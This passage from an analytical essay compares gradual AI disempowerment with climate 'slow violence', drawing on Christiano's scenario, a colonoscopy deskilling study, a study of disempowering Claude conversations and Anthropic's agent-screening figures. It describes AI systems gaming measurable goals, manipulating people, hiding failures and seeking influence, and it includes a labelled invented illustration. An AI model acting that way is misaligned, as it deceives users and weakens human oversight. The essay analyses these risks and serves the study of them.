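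The legal scholar Sue Anne Teo (2025) makes the most developed case in *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights*. She argues that AI wears away the assumptions behind human rights as a whole, as well as breaching particular rights such as privacy, which lawyers usually focus on. She looks for this erosion at three levels.

One is the individual. Human rights law gives people a way to challenge someone far more powerful, but they can only use it if they know what happened to them and who did it. Teo thinks AI makes both harder to find out. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and for several years it used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which claims to check. Officials who reviewed a high-scoring claim could not see why the software had flagged it, so they could not tell the parents. Rebera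 and colleagues (2025) use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the lasting distress of being unable to make sense of such an event, and argue that AI makes it more likely.

Another level is the reasoning behind particular rights. Teo's companion article, *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* (2025), describes systems that group people by their likeness to others and infer other details about them. A shop might guess that a customer is pregnant because she buys what pregnant customers buy. People usually think of a breach of privacy as somebody finding out a secret about a particular person, but it is hard to say which secret the shop found out, since it has not read her letters or asked her doctor, and she may never learn of the guess.

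The last level is human dignity, which lawyers can turn to when no specific right fits. Teo identifies four readings: not treating people as instruments, protecting vulnerable groups, respecting each person's self-worth and autonomy, and protecting humanity in general. She argues that even broad readings cannot deal with some of the challenges AI poses. If a lonely man chooses to talk to a chatbot every evening and feels respected by it, it is not obvious that anyone has violated his dignity. Yet Harvard Kennedy School, introducing an interview with Teo, notes that chatbots that feel like friends can also "goad dangerous or self-destructive behavior".

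The Dutch case partly supports many policymakers' assumption that existing rights can cover new technology. In 2021 the country's data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million under ordinary privacy law, but this was years after families had lost their savings.

Teo uses "violence" more loosely than Nixon does. Nixon's victims are people with tumours and poisoned wells, whereas Teo's is primarily a body of law, and people suffer as it weakens. Her claim about the law itself is stronger. In *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations*, Teo (2022) had already found that human rights law fits AI badly in three respects: how noticeable a harm is, how it unfolds over time and what caused it. Courts have faced the same problems in climate cases. The Swiss women's case suggests one way round them, since an association could sue without proving that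 any individual member qualified as a victim.

### AI's energy, water and waste

Other writers apply the term "slow violence" to AI's physical footprint. Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, points out that chatbot users don't see the data centre, its cooling system or the factory that made its chips. Utz cites research finding that training OpenAI's GPT-4 used 6% of the water supply of West Des Moines, Iowa, in a single month. Making the hardware accounts for most of generative AI's toxic pollution and use of scarce materials. Utz wants chatbots to display the energy and water each request uses, as food packets list calories.

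The environmental damage from data centres is slow violence in Nixon's original sense, from a new source. Much of this damage is itself climate change, so no analogy is needed. But it is separate from the harm that worries Teo. A data centre that ran on clean power and recycled water could still host the software that flagged the Dutch parents.

### Whether there is a measurement and a cause

When scientists began measuring carbon dioxide continuously at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, the air held about 315 parts per million. It now holds more than 420. The UN's climate science panel estimates that every trillion tonnes of the gas warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so each year's emissions add nearly 0.02°C. A tonne has the same effect whether it comes from a Chinese steelworks or a Texan pickup truck. *Climate,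 Science, and the FCC* (2026) can therefore trace the threat to "the accumulation of greenhouse gases" and call for commitments that others can verify.

Gradual AI erosion has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A spelling checker and a program that recommends who gets parole may run on the same chips, but adding up their computing time would not show how much influence people had lost. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) reviews effects on workers, researchers, small firms, public institutions, consumers and communities near data centres, but gives no single measure of the damage to human rights.

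It is unclear what a measure of gradual AI erosion should capture. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity, unlike a company or an army, has no central authority or stated goals. It defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. This capacity could shrink for years without anyone trying to use it and discovering the loss.

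Counting the tasks people hand to AI would not solve the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, argues that deferring to a chatbot is not harmful in itself, but becomes disempowering if it distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to make value judgments that are not really their own or act against their values. A count of delegated decisions would treat a patient who takes the correct dose because a chatbot recommended it the same as a man who leaves his wife because a chatbot wrongly convinced him she was lying, even though only the man has lost anything by deferring.

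Defenders of the comparison could argue that climate science also started without agreement, and that research on AI may be at an earlier stage of the same process. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar argued that carbon dioxide was already warming the planet, and most meteorologists doubted him. The UN panel first found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995. But Callendar had decades of thermometer readings and an even older physical theory to draw on, while researchers on AI have not yet agreed on what to measure.

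Because governments know what causes climate change, they also know that the remedy is to stop adding greenhouse gases. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren suspects that climate change and AI safety both mainly lack political will, not technical solutions. That may be true of some AI risks, but Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for addressing gradual disempowerment.

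### Who is responsible

*The Slow Violence of Emerging Technologies [part one]*, a newsletter essay, argues that "Where there is harm, there is a perpetrator". It objects that people credit inventions to individual geniuses but discuss the resulting damage as if nobody had caused it.

The sources of AI erosion look concentrated, much like those of climate damage. Richard Heede traced 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions up to 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. The AI industry may be more concentrated still, since a few companies control most of the advanced computing power, cloud services and leading models. A regulator would have few companies to deal with, as governments did with the makers of CFCs.

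The best argument against the comparison is that AI suppliers do not decide how much influence people lose. A litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, but the influence lost to an AI model depends on how it is used. A ministry that uses AI to check its arithmetic gives up very little influence, while one that lets the same model decide asylum claims gives up a lot. In line with this, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI risks by their causes, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors. A campaign against the model's developer might not change the ministry's decision to use it for asylum claims.

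The public may settle on someone to blame anyway. Jedlička notes that the political reaction to a company's layoffs depends less on whether AI really caused them than on whom people hold responsible. This makes a culprit easier to find, but it also raises the risk of blaming the wrong one.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) takes the comparison too far by likening people who dismiss the risk from advanced AI to climate change deniers. Climate change deniers reject a conclusion that climate scientists share because many independent measurements support it, including a century of temperature records. People who doubt the argument for gradual disempowerment are questioning a forecast, and prominent AI researchers still disagree widely about what AI will do.

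### Whether people choose what harms them

People who lose influence to AI may be paying for a subscription and enjoying it, whereas the residents of Freetown did not ask for 118 storage tanks, and the Carteret Islanders burned very little of the oil that is raising the sea around them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the source of the danger, AI that can do many kinds of work, as something people largely want. It concludes that the risk is hard to control at its source, so governments would mostly have to manage how society absorbs AI and make sure people's needs are met.

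Fossil fuels are desirable too. A commuter in Houston enjoys her car and also suffers the hotter summers. The typical AI user is more like her than like someone in Freetown, so AI is reasonably comparable to climate change in rich countries but not to the cases Nixon writes about.

People don't always have much choice about using AI, though. Utz notes that Google has built Gemini into its office software and that Anthropic has brought Claude to the Chrome browser and Microsoft Office, so suggestions can appear without users asking for them. People also choose badly. Utz cites a 2025 study in which users turned down AI help that would have improved their work and accepted help that made it worse. Many people never choose at all. A job applicant doesn't decide whether an AI filters their CV, and a clerk has little say when their employer has to adopt AI to match a cheaper rival.

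Even so, using AI is pleasant and convenient, which makes the word "violence" hard to apply. A translator who lets a machine write her first drafts probably doesn't think of herself as a victim.

### Whether the poor bear the cost

The victims of slow violence that Nixon describes are mostly poor, and some of AI's harms already follow this pattern. A *Time* investigation, recounted by UMass Lowell, found that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to label large amounts of disturbing text so that ChatGPT would produce less of it. The work harmed them, and ChatGPT's users saw none of it. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* argues more broadly that AI concentrates wealth among an elite, mainly in the Global North, while labour exploitation and environmental damage fall on the South.

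Governments also use automated tools on people with little power to object. Tech Policy Press' *Dissent and resistance to Silicon Valley AI narratives* counts tools for governing the poor as a form of "digitally-enabled slow violence". For *Slow violence of automation of borders*, Nikunen interviewed migrants and officials in Finland and found that AI, shaped by national policy, helps sort migrants into the deserving and the undeserving. A rejected asylum seeker has no vote in Finland and may soon be in another country, so she is as easy to overlook as the people Nixon describes.

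Gradual disempowerment is different because it would reach almost everyone, including accountants, civil servants and eventually ministers. Jedlička points out that many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the workers earlier machines replaced. Journalists are among those threatened, so if news editors neglect slow harm partly because it happens to other people, they should neglect this harm less.

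Poor people could still be harmed first and most severely. A country with no AI companies cannot tax their profits to pay its citizens an income, and a garment worker in Dhaka has fewer savings to live on than a lawyer in London. But gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is not mainly a harm to the poor.

### Whether the change is too slow to notice

*AI Risk Skepticism* compares climate change to a "soft takeoff", in which AI overtakes people step by step, because the temperature rises by a few degrees over a century. But few people would call AI's progress in 2026 slow. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi explains that "gradual" only means slower than in the usual stories of sudden takeover, so a gradual process in this sense could still finish within a few decades.

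A shifting baseline hides slow change much better than fast change. Suppose the share of a government's decisions that people make falls by 60 percentage points, and everyone compares the present with five years ago. They notice a drop of 10 points at any one time if the fall takes 30 years, but up to 50 points if it takes six. The five-year lag comes from research on weather, and nobody knows whether people adjust to new technology at the same speed.

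Polls suggest that the American public has not simply got used to AI. According to figures Dahlgren cites, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in September 2025. If people were resetting their baseline every few years, concern might well have stayed flat. But the question covers everything from chatbots to fake videos, so the rise does not show that anyone has noticed a loss of influence.

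AI's abilities can also improve much faster than institutions change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will arrive slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, accepts these limits on adoption but argues that they understate AI's impact.

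If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have more time to respond but will notice less of the change, because their baseline will shift along with it. Hospitals might hand diagnosis over to AI one department at a time over 20 years, and no doctor would remember the year it happened. If AI spreads faster, as their critics expect, people will be more likely to notice the change but will have less time to respond.

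### Whether AI weakens the ability to notice

Some people fear that gradual AI erosion will weaken people's ability to recognise the harm it does. Slow climate damage is different, because warming did not impair scientists' ability to measure it, although oil companies encouraged doubt about climate science. Leaded petrol is a closer precedent because lead damages children's brains, though it did not stop researchers from proving the harm.

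The worry about AI is that it could impair the people and institutions whose job is to catch mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) treats short-sighted policymaking as one way people could gradually lose influence. For example, a benefits agency might close a three-person appeals panel that takes six weeks over each case because software can review the same case in a second. The agency would then lose the panel's disagreements, which were also how it found out that its rules were wrong.

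*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* asks whether a society whose judgement has already declined could still recognise the problem and coordinate a response. Kulveit and colleagues assume people can correct institutions that go wrong, but this ability may be weaker than they think even before AI damages it.

The institutions for monitoring gradual AI erosion are also weak. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, contrasts a handful of underfunded national AI safety institutes with climate institutions built over 40 years, including the UN's science panel, the Paris Agreement and compulsory climate reporting by listed Australian companies. AI did not cause this gap, but the gap leaves fewer people in place to raise the alarm about AI than there were for the climate.

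There is a good case on the other side. One objection in the discussion of *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism* is that "humans aren't stupid". The public already distrusts AI and will probably react once its power is obvious, so assuming that everyone will carry on regardless is a "sleepwalker bias". AI could even improve people's judgement, for example by reading ten thousand benefit decisions and showing a journalist which families an agency had treated unfairly.

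Researchers have so far studied gradual AI erosion mostly in individual users, as *Who's in Charge?* does. Its findings cannot show whether a parliament or a newspaper that relies on AI becomes better or worse at noticing its own mistakes.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In his reading of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse. He calls this technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

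Jedlička has plenty of historical counterexamples to draw on. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and demanded rules to protect their work. Jedlička expects more of this, and imagines a resistance movement of people displaced by the AI industry facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on it.

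He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary rules. These differences could lead to different outcomes in each place, some of them reversible.

Jedlička thinks that if enough people come to believe AI is about to transform everything, their reaction could redirect or halt its development before it does. He calls this a "social singularity". Climate forecasts can change behaviour too, but awareness alone does not slow a melting glacier. A loss of human influence consists largely of people's own decisions, so a convincing warning could in principle prevent more of the harm.

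However, resistance often fails. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms stayed in use. Climate campaigners have marched, sued and won elections for decades, but global emissions have kept rising. Kulveit and colleagues can also argue that protest will become harder if states no longer need human police and soldiers.

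Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could proceed much as "Gradual Disempowerment" describes for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He also says that some risks become apparent only after they are deeply entrenched, citing fossil fuels and climate change. So he disputes the predicted outcome more than the claim that people might notice late.

The history of monarchy shows how hard this question is to settle. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say over them. Defenders of the gradual scenario see this as humanity's future, in which people keep their titles but lose their power. Sceptics reply that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. Both sides are partly right, because the break in the 1600s was violent, but the monarchy lost much of its remaining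 power over the next two hundred years with little fuss.

### Whether handing over tasks is just progress

A more basic objection is that handing over decisions may not be harmful at all. Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, points out that the people now in charge are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If an AI system reliably does what people want and does it better, giving it more responsibility could increase their effective control, and refusing could be "a grave mistake". Similarly, people who fly on autopilot do not usually feel they have lost influence over where they are going.

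Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is convincing only in scenarios where the AI systems do not really share people's goals or a few people use them to take power from everyone else. Both are serious, but neither is a case of everybody losing control while each system works as intended.

Kulveit has replied that an institution's AI will serve the institution, and that the people nominally in charge may have little real power. A tax office's AI, for example, could work entirely in the tax office's interest. Davidson asks in response why those people would not see this coming and change the system's goals. The dispute is over whether a minister who receives excellent advice from an AI, but can no longer judge it, is still making the decision.

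New technology has usually left people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because economies and states have always needed people. No society has ever managed without human work, so there is no historical evidence on whether people would still benefit if they were no longer needed.

Davidson adds that a slow threat leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it much better as it unfolds and could use AI to help. Climate change fits this view poorly. Governments promised more than 30 years ago to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and emissions are higher now than they were then, even though governments understand the problem far better. The response to ozone depletion fits Davidson's view better, but ozone-depleting chemicals had few producers and cheap substitutes.

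### Where the comparison holds and fails

Gradual AI erosion is most like slow climate damage in how the harm builds up. In both cases, many acts that seem reasonable to the people doing them add up to damage that nobody intended, and a small number of companies supply what makes that damage possible.

The comparison fails on measurement, because influence has no unit and its loss has no single agreed cause. For gradual disempowerment, it also fails on who is harmed and whether they chose it, because most people would lose influence and many would enjoy the services that replaced them. Underpaid data labellers, families wrongly accused of fraud and migrants at automated borders fit Nixon's description much more closely, so a writer could apply his term "slow violence" to their cases with little distortion.

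Nobody has shown whether people's influence will shrink slowly enough for a shifting baseline to hide the loss, or whether AI will make institutions worse at noticing it. If it does, the climate precedent will be too optimistic, because climate scientists could at least trust their instruments.

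## Applying the lessons to stories of gradual AI disempowerment

A campaigner writing about people losing influence to AI first has to decide what to look up, because there is no obvious equivalent to a record of the winters when a lake froze. One of the best-known stories of such a loss, for example, contains almost nothing that a reader could check.

### Christiano's story

In March 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong. The first half describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that begins when machine learning improves people's ability to reach measurable goals much faster than their ability to reach other goals. This happens because machine learning can test a huge number of strategies against a measurable result. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works.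 Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

Institutions use AI to pursue goals they can measure. Companies use it to increase profit, police forces to reduce complaints, and legislators to look as if they are solving problems. At first these measures roughly track what people care about. Later, manipulation becomes the easiest way to improve them, so the police hide their failures and companies mislead their customers. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers persuade them that they are having an effect on the world.

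For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the system grows more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense a problem, but their campaigns for reform are badly aimed, and countries that slow down fall behind. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, because incomes are rising and the change looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

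(The second half of the post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and ends in a sudden breakdown.)

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome with a different cause. They argue that institutions stop needing people, whereas Christiano argues that institutions become extremely good at pursuing the wrong metrics.

### Where the story is abstract

The story refers to those who lose influence as "we", or sometimes "human reasoning". Bob and Alice are the only individuals, and they disappear after illustrating the point about voting. The story has no dates. It starts "right now", and the word "eventually" appears six times in the first half. A reader cannot tell whether the police begin suppressing complaints in 2030 or 2090, or how many complaints they used to investigate.

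It is also unclear who could have prevented the outcome. All the reformers and cautious governments mentioned fail, so readers get little idea of what to do.

Christiano had reasons to write this way. His post was for people who already worked on AI safety, and it warns that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". A story with a turning point would also misrepresent the loss if the loss really has none.

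In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he was more specific about one part of the process. He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers, and argued that people would at some point be unable to take it back, because they would have no alternative workforce and nearly everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would oppose the change. An outsider could check whether an institution can still take its work back.

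### Endoscopists working without AI

A fixed record needs a measurement from before AI arrived and the same measurement afterwards. Medicine has one of the few examples. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors performed without this help once they were used to it.

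Four Polish centres began using AI routinely for colonoscopies in late 2021 but still did some without it. Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill was the cause, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

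Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that doctors had come to rely on AI too much. A comment published with the study called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling and warned of a "quiet erosion" of skills (quoted in Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*).

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, was more cautious, telling Science Media Centre Spain that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). That December, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) published a reply to the study in the same journal and under the same title.

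The study is good evidence that unaided detection fell at these centres, but weaker evidence that AI caused the fall. Doctors may have been more hurried in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not adjust for. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, which is below the unaided rate in the first and hard to explain by lost skill alone. A comparison with similar centres that never adopted AI would have helped separate the effect of AI from these other factors.

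### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The endoscopists lost some ability to find adenomas, but nobody showed that they had lost any say over their patients' treatment. *Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring influence, at least over people's own lives. Its four researchers, two of them from the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Other Claude models read the conversations in the researchers' place and rated how far each one risked distorting the user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions.

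The most common serious problem was a severe risk of a distorted picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. In another 0.018%, users had acted in a way that did not reflect their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. Some of these users wrote, "It wasn't me." About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

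These rates are rough. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so that is a lenient test. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they would not have counted someone who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again. The rate of actual harm is therefore probably higher than measured.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose over the year, including within the riskiest subjects. This isn't clear evidence that Claude became more disempowering, because the people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

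Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were less satisfied when they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. We would expect this from Christiano's story, since approval is easier to measure than good judgment. A company's satisfaction scores would therefore be a poor record of whether people are losing influence.

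### Who leads the research at Anthropic

Anthropic has also published figures on its own dependence on AI, estimating in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

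The estimate relies on ratings that Anthropic's own models gave, on a scale adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and asks readers to point out missing tasks. A different list could change the percentage but would probably still show a large rise.

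"Leads" means more than doing the work. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the concern that AI will move from collaborating to making the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. The 26% figure does not show whether Anthropic's staff could have overruled those decisions, or would have known when to.

Another of the company's figures is more relevant to that question. The company screens every action its AI agents take, and in August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion, or about one in 47,000. That rate alone doesn't show whether the agents rarely try anything they shouldn't or the screening misses a good deal.

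More figures of this kind may not settle the wider argument either. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends collecting such data. But it also points out that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can disagree about where it is heading even when they see the same new data.

### Why delegation alone is not disempowerment

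Presenting the 26% as a quarter of the way to losing control could mislead readers. The head of a laboratory who gives a quarter of the experiments to a capable deputy, for example, may have more influence over the research than before, because she has time to think about which questions matter.

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's influence either. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of navigators who can no longer steer by the stars but have GPS. Handing over tasks can even leave people with more demanding work. Anthropic's economic research suggests that if Claude took over the tasks people already use it for, property managers would spend less time on bookkeeping and more on negotiating contracts, though travel agents would be left mostly selling tickets and collecting payments.

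Delegation becomes disempowering when people can no longer judge the work, change its direction or take it back. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas without AI is also less able to notice when the AI misses one, even if her patients are better off with the AI on most days.

### Three possible markers

None of these figures is a yes/no record, the kind that made a warming climate more noticeable in the frozen lake experiments. The answers to three questions might provide such a record.

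The most useful indicator of gradual disempowerment is probably whether people can have decisions about them reviewed by a human who can see the reasons and change the outcome. An auditor could collect each agency's rules and staff numbers every year and file test appeals to find out what happens in practice. In the European Union, the auditor could start from data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions.

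The marker's wording matters, because one that recorded only whether a human was involved would have shown "yes" during the Dutch benefits scandal, even though the officials who reviewed the flagged claims could not see the software's reasons. Workload can make a review meaningless too. If three reviewers each work 1,600 hours a year and receive 40,000 appeals between them, they have about seven minutes per appeal. The marker could also make a loss of human involvement look harmful when it isn't, since software might correct more wrongful decisions than a tired official would.

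Another marker could be whether professionals still meet a minimum standard without AI. For colonoscopy, this needs a regular sample of unaided procedures and a pass mark. European guidelines have used a minimum detection rate of 25% for screening people over 50. By that standard, the Polish centres would have gone from a pass to a fail, though not all their patients were in that group. They would have passed both times with a mark of 20% and failed both times with 30%, so someone has to set the mark before seeing the results.

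Small samples would also produce false alarms. A doctor whose true detection rate is 28.4% would fall below 25% by chance in about one in five samples of 100 patients. For a centre with the same true rate and 800 patients, the chance is under 2%.

The third marker follows from Christiano's point about taking work back. It would record whether, in the past year, an institution has run for a full working day without its AI. The data would be a dated log of each trial, with the number of cases handled and the errors made. Managers could cheat by choosing a quiet day or postponing difficult cases. A failed trial might not mean much either, because a hospital can't run without electricity, yet few people would say that the power company controls the doctors.

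Christiano's story contains a warning about all three. Once an institution's reputation depends on a marker, the institution will look for the easiest way to satisfy it, as his police force does with complaints. Unannounced checks by outsiders would make this harder, but only if the outsiders can publish what they find. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't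 check much of the evidence behind them.

### A passage rewritten

Christiano describes in two sentences how police drive down complaints and make people feel more secure, at first legitimately and later by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. The version below is an illustration with invented places, people and figures.

> In 2026, anyone in Carrow who complained about the police could ask for an investigator, who would watch the officers' video and could reject their account. The city received 1,140 complaints that year. In 2029 the council bought an AI system to answer them, and told the supplier to aim for fewer open complaints and more satisfied residents. The system learned which replies made people give up. The last investigator retired in 2031, and the council did not replace her. By 2034 the city was receiving 310 complaints a year, and nine residents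 in ten said they felt safe. That March, officers looking for someone else broke down Denise Pratt's door. She complained the same night and got a kind reply within a minute. She wrote four more times asking for somebody to watch the video, but nobody did. Every year the city auditor files test complaints to see whether residents can still get a human review. The tests succeeded every year from 2026 to 2030 and have failed every year since. On 14 June the council will vote on renewing the contract, and it can insist on an investigator before it signs. Residents may speak at the meeting. Forty residents spoke at a similar meeting in Holt, the next town, and the town hired two investigators that autumn.

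### What supports each change

The auditor's yearly result has the best experimental support, from the frozen lake experiments. But those experiments tested climate charts, and nobody knows whether the effect carries over to a sentence about test complaints. The year 2026 gives readers a fixed point of comparison, which should help if their own sense of normal has moved, although no experiment has tested this directly.

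Denise Pratt is an invented character, included because Nixon and the writers he admires use individuals to make slow harm easier to follow. The evidence that this changes readers is moderate at best, since the effect of climate stories was no longer detectable after a month. The searches that followed Adam Raine's death are more encouraging, but Raine was a real boy, and readers may care less about a fictional person.

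The support for naming the council comes more from courts and campaigns than from experiments. European judges could fault Switzerland partly because a specific government had missed a target with a deadline. It seems reasonable that readers also need to know whom to write to, but none of the message experiments tested this separately.

The vote and the success in Holt draw on the efficacy message in Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy. The megastudy is the strongest evidence that any of the changes would affect what people do, though the researchers detected no effect two weeks later. The passage only partly matches the message, which described real campaigns and appealed to the emotional rewards of taking part. A published version should replace Holt with a real town.

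### Where the new version overstates

The rewritten passage is easier to picture than Christiano's, but much less likely to come true. If it depended on only five independent details, each with a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 3%. Readers may still find it more convincing because it is so specific. Christiano could be right about the general direction even if nothing like Carrow happens.

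The passage also assumes that the AI system caused the fall in complaints. In a real city, the police might have improved, or residents might have stopped complaining for reasons unrelated to the software. A reporter would need a separate source, such as a survey that the police did not run, before blaming the software. The broken door has the same weakness as the burning tap in *Gasland*, because it is the most vivid moment in the story but AI had nothing to do with it.

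Carrow's problem is also much easier to solve than the one Christiano describes. The council signed one bad contract and can fix it in one evening. In Christiano's story, the same thing happens in companies, parliaments and police forces at once, and the people trying to repair it depend on AI themselves. A reader who helped win back two investigators would have done something worthwhile, but might wrongly conclude that the larger danger had passed.

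Adding the real figures to make the passage more credible could mislead readers, because none of them shows people losing influence over a public institution. The Polish study covers three months of unaided work at four centres, the Claude study covers private conversations, and the 26% describes research inside one AI company. Next to Denise Pratt's story, they would look like early signs of what happened in Carrow, and so far nobody has shown that they are.
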